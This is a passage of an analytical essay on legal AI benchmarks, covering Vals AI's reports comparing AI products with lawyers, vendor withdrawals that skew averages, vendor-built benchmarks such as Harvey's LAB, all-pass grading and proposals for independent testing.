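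On that assumption, Counsel Stack's 4-point lead over ChatGPT could be due to chance, and the order of the three legal products means almost nothing. ChatGPT's 5-point lead over the lawyers is borderline, while Counsel Stack's 9-point lead is probably real. Vals later had the same problem with a larger test, the 413-question Legal Research Bench. Drozdov and colleagues compared each model with the next one down the ranking and could tell the two models apart in only two of the twelve pairs. They concluded that the results support "tiers rather than a strict ordering".

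### What the lawyers' score can show

This margin of error accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of lawyers. All the lawyers came from one firm, and Vals did not name it or say how many took part. Lawyers from another firm might have scored 5 or 10 points higher, enough to erase most of the products' lead. The Lawyer Baseline measures how one group did under one set of instructions, so it can't show how good lawyers in general are at legal research, or how good they could be.

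The conditions probably lowered the lawyers' score. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that they averaged 1,400 seconds a question, or about 23 minutes, which is roughly 78 hours for the whole set. The AI products took between a few seconds and five minutes. Hurlburt inferred from the lawyers' short times that the questions were "on the simpler end of the research spectrum", and most of them seemed to have a single answer. If that is right, the test provides little evidence about research that takes days.

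As in February, the lawyers lost marks for writing briefly. Vals noted that their answers were often correct but left out part of what the firms had asked for. But the lawyers got fewer zeros than the AI products, so a firm that considers a completely wrong answer the worst outcome might prefer their record despite the lower average. Drozdov and colleagues, however, say on the Legal Research Bench website that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may read as sound while leaving out a critical point.

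A short answer can still be complete. The attorneys who wrote the model answers for Drozdov and colleagues covered every required point in an average of 536 words, while the strongest AI models used far more. Those attorneys were writing the answer key, and they and their reviewers spent about four hours on each question, so the October lawyers' omissions may have had more to do with time and instructions than with ability.

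Elevate, the legal services company that had criticised the lack of detail in the February report, made a broader objection in *Debunking the Myth* (2025). It had spent six months on a paper about the first report because it did not accept the "better than humans" claim at face value. The second report came out just as Elevate was about to publish, so its detailed criticism was of the February study. In August, Elevate had also pointed out that Vals itself had called that study no more than a "vibe check".

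Vals addressed part of the complaint in October by publishing its full scoring guide and naming several of the evaluators. But Elevate had also asked whether an evaluation gives readers the information they need for their own decisions, and the second report still falls short on that. A firm buying a research tool needs to know whether its lawyers do better work with the tool than without it, but Vals only tested AI tools on their own against lawyers who weren't using AI.

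### Tromans's reading

In Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (20 October 2025), Tromans wrote that he was not surprised the AI products had won, because legal databases are vast, a lawyer can search them almost indefinitely, and generative AI is good at handling language. He also welcomed the result, since tools that couldn't do well on this kind of task "wouldn't be much use for anything else". He suggested that clients who were paying a lot for legal research might want to talk to their law firm.

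His main reservation was that the lawyers did not seem to have a strong incentive to spend long on each question, and had no supervising partner to send an answer back and ask for more context. With both, he would have expected them to do "a lot better".

This is persuasive for a question like the one about the Federal Trade Commission, where a partner would probably have asked about the exceptions. It also fits his 2024 account of how firms work, in which senior lawyers add the points that juniors miss. But the AI products' answers were first drafts too, and a partner can also ask a chatbot for more context. Tromans's reservation is a good reason not to treat 69% as the limit of what lawyers can do, but it doesn't show that supervised lawyers would beat supervised AI.

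He also stressed that research is only part of a lawyer's job. The study did not test whether the products could appear before a judge or plan a litigation strategy with a client. Waters told him that it had also left out research for court filings, "which is really where we've seen the big issues" with public chatbots. That is a large omission, because invented citations have caused so much trouble in court.

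Tromans accepted that a firm could use ChatGPT alone for questions like these. He thought legal products still offered extras, such as workflow features and connections to a firm's own documents, but would have to justify their price with more than simple answers. Krishnan attributed ChatGPT's result to rapid improvement in the underlying models, which had become better at using the web and hallucinated less. He expected the gap in sources to keep narrowing. Waters was mildly surprised that the gap existed at all, and suspected that AI companies could close it easily. She agreed that accuracy was not all that mattered, but said that qualities that depend on the user are very hard to measure on a large scale.

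Krishnan also saw a continuing role for lawyers. He said in *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* that a tool that is right 70% of the time still leaves 30% of the work where human input is "really valuable". But nobody knows beforehand which answers are wrong, so a lawyer has to check all of them, a burden Tromans had complained about in June 2024.

Tromans concluded that no single test is enough and that the sector needs "a basket of evals". He wanted lawyers to use them less to judge individual companies than to signal that they expect provable accuracy that keeps rising. This repeats his compass argument and has the same weakness for a buyer who has to choose a product now. But it is a sensible response to the October results, because several tests with different questions and different lawyers would show whether the 5-to-9-point lead persists.

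Vals has since added one test, Legal Research Bench, which it updates often. On 5 November 2026, the leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues maintain for the test covered 91 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first, with 55.8% of its answers completely right. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in their paper, had 43.8% on the same 208 questions. But the leaderboard ranks language models rather than the products vendors build on them, and it includes no score for lawyers.

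## Can a test be independent if vendors decide whether to appear in it?

Vals AI controls the questions and marking in its studies, but vendors decide whether their own scores appear. A Vals report can therefore be right about every product it includes and still give the wrong impression of legal AI as a whole. This risk was greatest in October 2025, when the three largest legal research vendors were missing.

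### Who was missing, and why

| Vendor | February 2025 | October 2025 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | Withdrew | Did not enter | Reportedly a product upgrade (February); none (October) |
| Thomson Reuters | Took part | Did not enter | None |
| vLex | Took part, but withdrew from one task | Entered, then withdrew | The October study was not designed for enterprise AI tools |

LawSites reported the October explanations after getting responses from all three companies. vLex added that it was open to future studies that fitted its focus. Harvey was also absent, but Legal IT Insider pointed out that legal research had only recently become relevant to it, after it integrated its product with LexisNexis in June.

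vLex had a point. Vals promises to test each product in the way it was designed to be used, yet in October it left out their specialised workflows. On the other hand, the questions came from large law firms, which are exactly the customers an "enterprise" research tool is for. vLex had also agreed to take part, and it's hard to see what it learned about the design afterwards that it couldn't have asked about before.

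Thomson Reuters gave no reason in October, but it had published a possible one in February. Vals measured only the AI's first answer, whereas Thomson Reuters (2025) described legal research as a three-step process that begins with that answer. It argued that what matters is how often the researcher ends up with the right answer and how long the whole process takes. It said errors in the first answer "can have very little impact" on either, as long as they aren't excessive and the links to primary law are good.

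A test of the whole process would tell a buyer more than either Vals report did, but Thomson Reuters did not apply its objection consistently. On 26 February 2025, Thomson Reuters (2025) promoted an article in which Raghu Ramanathan, president of its legal business, argued that speed and accuracy benchmarks misrepresent the value of legal AI. Vals published CoCounsel's accuracy scores the next day, and the company later advertised them.

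### The rules and the case for them

Vals tests a product only with the vendor's explicit approval, and the vendor can withdraw at any time before publication. No vendor sees the questions. For the October study, Vals issued an open call and invited the most widely used research vendors. Any product that customers already used for US legal research was eligible, though Vals limited the number of entrants to control time and cost. Vals disclosed "a customer relationship with one or more of the participants" but didn't name them.

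The main argument for requiring consent is that outsiders often can't test legal AI products without it, because vendors sell most of them only to institutions. The Stanford researchers had this problem with Westlaw. Consent also makes it easier to use a product properly. Before asking any questions, Vals checked with each vendor that its connection to the product worked. A vendor's involvement would probably also have prevented the Stanford team's first choice of Thomson Reuters tool, which was much criticised. A right to withdraw presumably persuades some cautious companies to enter.

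A vendor can wait for its score and publish it only if it is good. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the vendor chooses after answering them. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. A few favoured AI companies could privately test many versions of a model there and release only the best.

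Vals's customer relationships are harder to assess. According to the research firm Sacra, Vals earns its money from AI labs and from companies that want their systems evaluated. The AI lab OpenAI took part in October, but Vals did not say whether OpenAI was a customer. Blind marking limits favouritism in the scores, but not in choices such as what to test and which features to allow.

### What withdrawals do to an average

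Suppose that six products score 60, 64, 68, 76, 78 and 80, and that lawyers score 72. The products average 71, one point below the lawyers. If the three lowest-scoring products are withdrawn, the published average rises to 78, six points above the lawyers. The remaining scores are as accurate as before, so a buyer choosing among those three products loses nothing, but the comparison between AI and lawyers has reversed without anyone falsifying a score.

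Disclosing the withdrawals only partly solves the problem. A reader who knows that three products are missing, but not their scores, can work out only that the mean for all six is between 39 (if the missing three scored 0) and 89 (if they scored 100).

The same arithmetic shows roughly how fragile the October result is. The three legal products scored 78, 77 and 76. If vLex alone had joined them, it would have had to score 45 to pull their average down to the lawyers' 69. If all three big vendors had taken part, an average of 61 among them would have been enough. So one poor result probably wouldn't have changed the finding, but three mediocre ones would have. Nobody outside Vals and the vendors knows whether any of them would have scored that low.

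Vals was also less open about withdrawals in October than its rules for the February study had promised. In its account of who took part, it wrote only that vendors who had opted into legal research for the first report later "chose not to be included". It did not name vLex, whose withdrawal LawSites reported.

Vals could fix much of this by barring vendors from withdrawing once they have seen their scores, so that they couldn't hide bad ones. It would still need vendors' consent to test them, and they could still help set up the test. Some vendors would refuse to enter on those terms, probably most often those that expect to do badly, so the sample would still not be neutral.

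### Tromans and Wagner on taking part

Tromans wrote in his October article that Artificial Lawyer knew of at least one "big player" that had taken part and then did not want its results shown, "which is their prerogative". He thought the study would have been much more valuable to everyone if it had included the big legal data companies, because most lawyers use their products.

He then went through the likely excuses. Some companies complain that results are out of date by the time they appear. He agreed that three months is a long time in legal AI, but noted that the other vendors were "all in the same boat". A vendor might also say that the tasks suited its rivals better, though he didn't see how a legal research company could say that about legal research. He suspected that the bigger brands had more to lose. Their executives would not want the public to hear that they had scored below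 another company, even by 1% on one measure, when much of a large platform's value lies in its other features. He thought they should take part anyway, because evaluations are only really useful if they cover the tools most lawyers use as well as the newcomers.

His explanation is plausible but, as with the 2016 refusals, he quoted no vendor. If he is right, the way Vals reports its results is part of the problem. A 1-point gap on 200 questions is well within the margin of error, so a vendor that comes second by that much misses the headline even though the result doesn't show that its product is worse. Vals could reduce the risk to large vendors by grouping products into bands instead of ranking them.

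Tromans was too generous about the right to withdraw, however. Declining to enter a test is an ordinary commercial decision, but a vendor that leaves after seeing its score changes what everyone else can conclude from the test. Law firms could ask any vendor that withdrew to show them its results before they sign a contract.

Five months earlier, Jim Wagner, chief executive of the contracting company The Contract Network, had set out how to run a second Vals study in a guest article for Artificial Lawyer. In *The AI Benchmarking Tightrope*, Wagner (2025) faulted the first study because its results were six months old, some tasks may have had too little data, and the customer relationships raised doubts about impartiality.

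He wanted evaluators to publish their methods, funding and governance, and to explain how they manage conflicts of interest. He also wanted them to use large, varied sets of realistic tasks, retest current products on a rolling schedule, and rotate the hidden questions so that vendors can't train for them. He proposed a scorecard instead of a single accuracy figure. It would show precision, recall and the F-score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A tool with 90% recall and 60% precision has an F-score of 72%.

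Vals met some of these requests in its October study by publishing its scoring guide and cutting the delay to about three months. It still did not say which participants were its customers, and the study was another one-off. Wagner mentioned that companies had withdrawn from the first study, but none of his recommendations deals with withdrawals.

He also pointed out that most legal products run on the same few models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so their performance depends largely on those models, a point that has become more important since. His ideal benchmark would separate what the model contributes from what the legal vendor adds, though he doubted that anyone could build it.

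### Benchmarks that vendors write

In May 2026, two of the biggest vendors announced their own benchmarks. One was Thomson Reuters' CoCoBench. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes hundreds of tasks written by attorneys, which took more than 15,000 hours of legal and engineering work. Each task has a model answer, and the evaluation also checks whether a system's cited sources support its claims.

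The first results came in August. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reported on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each. CoCounsel finished each one in under eight minutes, and attorneys preferred its answer to the expert-written one on nearly 40% of them. Alexander did not report how often CoCounsel's answer was worse. He or she concluded that "the leaderboard changes" with this kind of evaluation, but gave no score for any other product.

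A vendor's choice of questions can affect its score more than the quality of its product does. Guha and colleagues looked at the dataset behind Paxton AI's 2024 claim of about 94% accuracy. The task was to tell whether one case had explicitly overruled another, and even simple programs that only check which words appear get nearly every answer right.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) is more open. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) released more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria, in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*. Each task gives an AI agent (a model that can open files, run code and write documents) a client's files and a short instruction like one from a partner to an associate. In one task, the agent has to find the change-of-control clauses in the contracts of a fictional software company about to be sold for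 $458 million, then write a memo on the risks. The memo has to meet 57 criteria.

Anyone can use LAB's public tasks, and outside evaluators run a separate set that Harvey keeps private. But as LawSites noted, Harvey is a market participant, and its team decided what counts as good legal work. Harvey also trains its models on a related set of tasks, LAB Diligence. A high LAB score would therefore mean less for a Harvey product than for a competitor's.

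### All-pass grading

Like Vals's Legal Research Bench, LAB uses all-pass grading, which gives no partial credit. Harvey argues that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the price or surface after closing.

The rule produces very low scores. LAB has about 62 criteria per task (75,000 ÷ 1,200). If an agent passes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a task with probability *p*⁶². At 95% per criterion it completes 4% of tasks, and at 99% it completes 54%. In July 2026, Harvey (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on its older benchmark, BigLaw Bench, and 2.5% on LAB. The tasks differ as well as the grading, but a reader who saw only one of those figures would get a very misleading impression of the model.

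A model's failures on different criteria are not really independent. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the best model passed 96.3% of criteria. If each task had 62 criteria and failures were independent, it would have completed about 10% of tasks, but it completed 27%. Its mistakes probably cluster in some tasks, and tasks with fewer criteria are also easier to complete.

All-pass grading suits work in which any omission could be serious. But some of LAB's criteria concern formatting, and a memo that misses one of those gets the same zero as a memo that overlooked a deal-breaking clause, which is unnecessarily harsh. A lawyer who will review the draft anyway may care more about how much needs fixing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, therefore also publishes the share of tasks on which a model missed no more than one or two criteria.

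### The outside runs

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, May 2026) reported a top score of 7.1% in Harvey's own first run. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a best score of 14.2%, with 13 of 28 models completing no tasks. Vals and Artificial Analysis have both since revised their versions, so the latest scores aren't comparable with these earlier ones or with each other. Each revised version uses 120 private tasks from Harvey. The December figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

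| | Vals AI (19 November 2026) | Artificial Analysis (early December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.1% | Astra for Law 6.2, 20.8% |
| Criteria passed by that system | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% (12th) | 15.0% (2nd) |
| AI judges | 2 | 3 |
| Separate check for hallucinations | No | Yes; a serious one means zero for the task |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in both but ranked ten places higher in the second. The hallucination check probably explains much of this, though the tools and judges also differ. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 serious hallucinations per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed 96.0% of the criteria, against GPT-6.2 Astra's 93.8%, but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. A checklist alone would have put Muse Spark ahead, a weakness the Vals marking of February 2025 shared.

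The order at the top of the Vals table is also uncertain. With 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of up to 4 points, and second place is only 2 points behind.

Outside runs have improved the benchmark. Vals found that the judges could not see tracked changes in contracts and fixed this, and Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no system could have met. The makers of publicly available models cannot block a test as legal vendors can, because an evaluator can pay for access.

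But these runs test models, while lawyers mostly buy products. CoCounsel and the products from Harvey and LexisNexis add their own databases, instructions and workflows, and none of them has a score in either table. The closest thing to a legal product is Astra for Law, which has its own legal search index. OpenAI launched it in September 2026 as a version of GPT-6 for legal research, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*. Its 6-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra might roughly measure what a legal layer adds to a model, which Wagner wanted to know, but with 120 tasks the gap could be due to chance.

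### Who else could run the tests

Guha and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, conclude that no single group has the money, the expertise and the right incentives. Vendors have the money and expertise but want to sell products. Law firms know the work, but a firm that finds a better tool gains by keeping quiet about it. Academics have less stake in the results, but they often lack access and money, and journals have little interest in repeat runs of an old benchmark. Public bodies have a duty to the whole market but too few AI specialists. Academics are not always fully independent either, since the paper discloses that Guha has consulted for Casetext, the company that created CoCounsel.

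They propose a different arrangement for each level of funding:

- **High:** A well-funded independent body chooses the tasks and systems, keeps the data private and repeats the tests regularly. Their model is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has evaluated facial recognition since 1994.
- **Medium:** A consortium divides the work. Public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the tests, law firms provide money and legal expertise, and vendors give technical help.
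- **Low:** Grants pay for narrow tests where errors would do most harm, such as chatbot advice on housing, bankruptcy or child custody.

The Vals reports most resemble the consortium, since law firms wrote the questions and vendors helped with the technology. But they lack a public body with a say in what to test. Litig can't afford to audit its own Charter, so it can't fill that role in the UK.

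Public money would not necessarily bring in absent vendors either, since companies submit their own systems even to NIST's facial recognition tests. As a stronger remedy, Guha and colleagues mention that regulators could require vendors to disclose internal test results or undergo specific evaluations before selling a product. They note that few current rules apply to legal AI products rather than to the lawyers who use them. Such a requirement therefore looks as distant as the regulator Tromans thought least likely in 2024.

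Something like the low-cost option already exists. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that Vals and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on helping people with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, but did better at explaining the law.

There is much less independent testing of the products that law firms buy. Ambrogi's *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (2026) names CoCounsel, Harvey and Legora as the big legal AI vendors at that year's main legal technology conference. As of early December 2026, no independent study appears to have compared those three, or any of them with LexisNexis, on the same current work. A September 2025 study listed on Artificial Lawyer's *GenAI Benchmarking* page included the smaller companies August, Brackets, GC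 AI and SimpleDocs. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes an outside test of a single product, Singapore's LawNet AI.

An anonymous post on the Legally India forum, *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, mentions a Singapore benchmark on which Harvey scored 7.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.2%. The post does not explain the questions, the marking or how anyone got access to Harvey, so the figures are weak evidence. The Vals report of February 2025 is still the best independent comparison of leading products, but it covered Harvey and CoCounsel as they were about two years ago.
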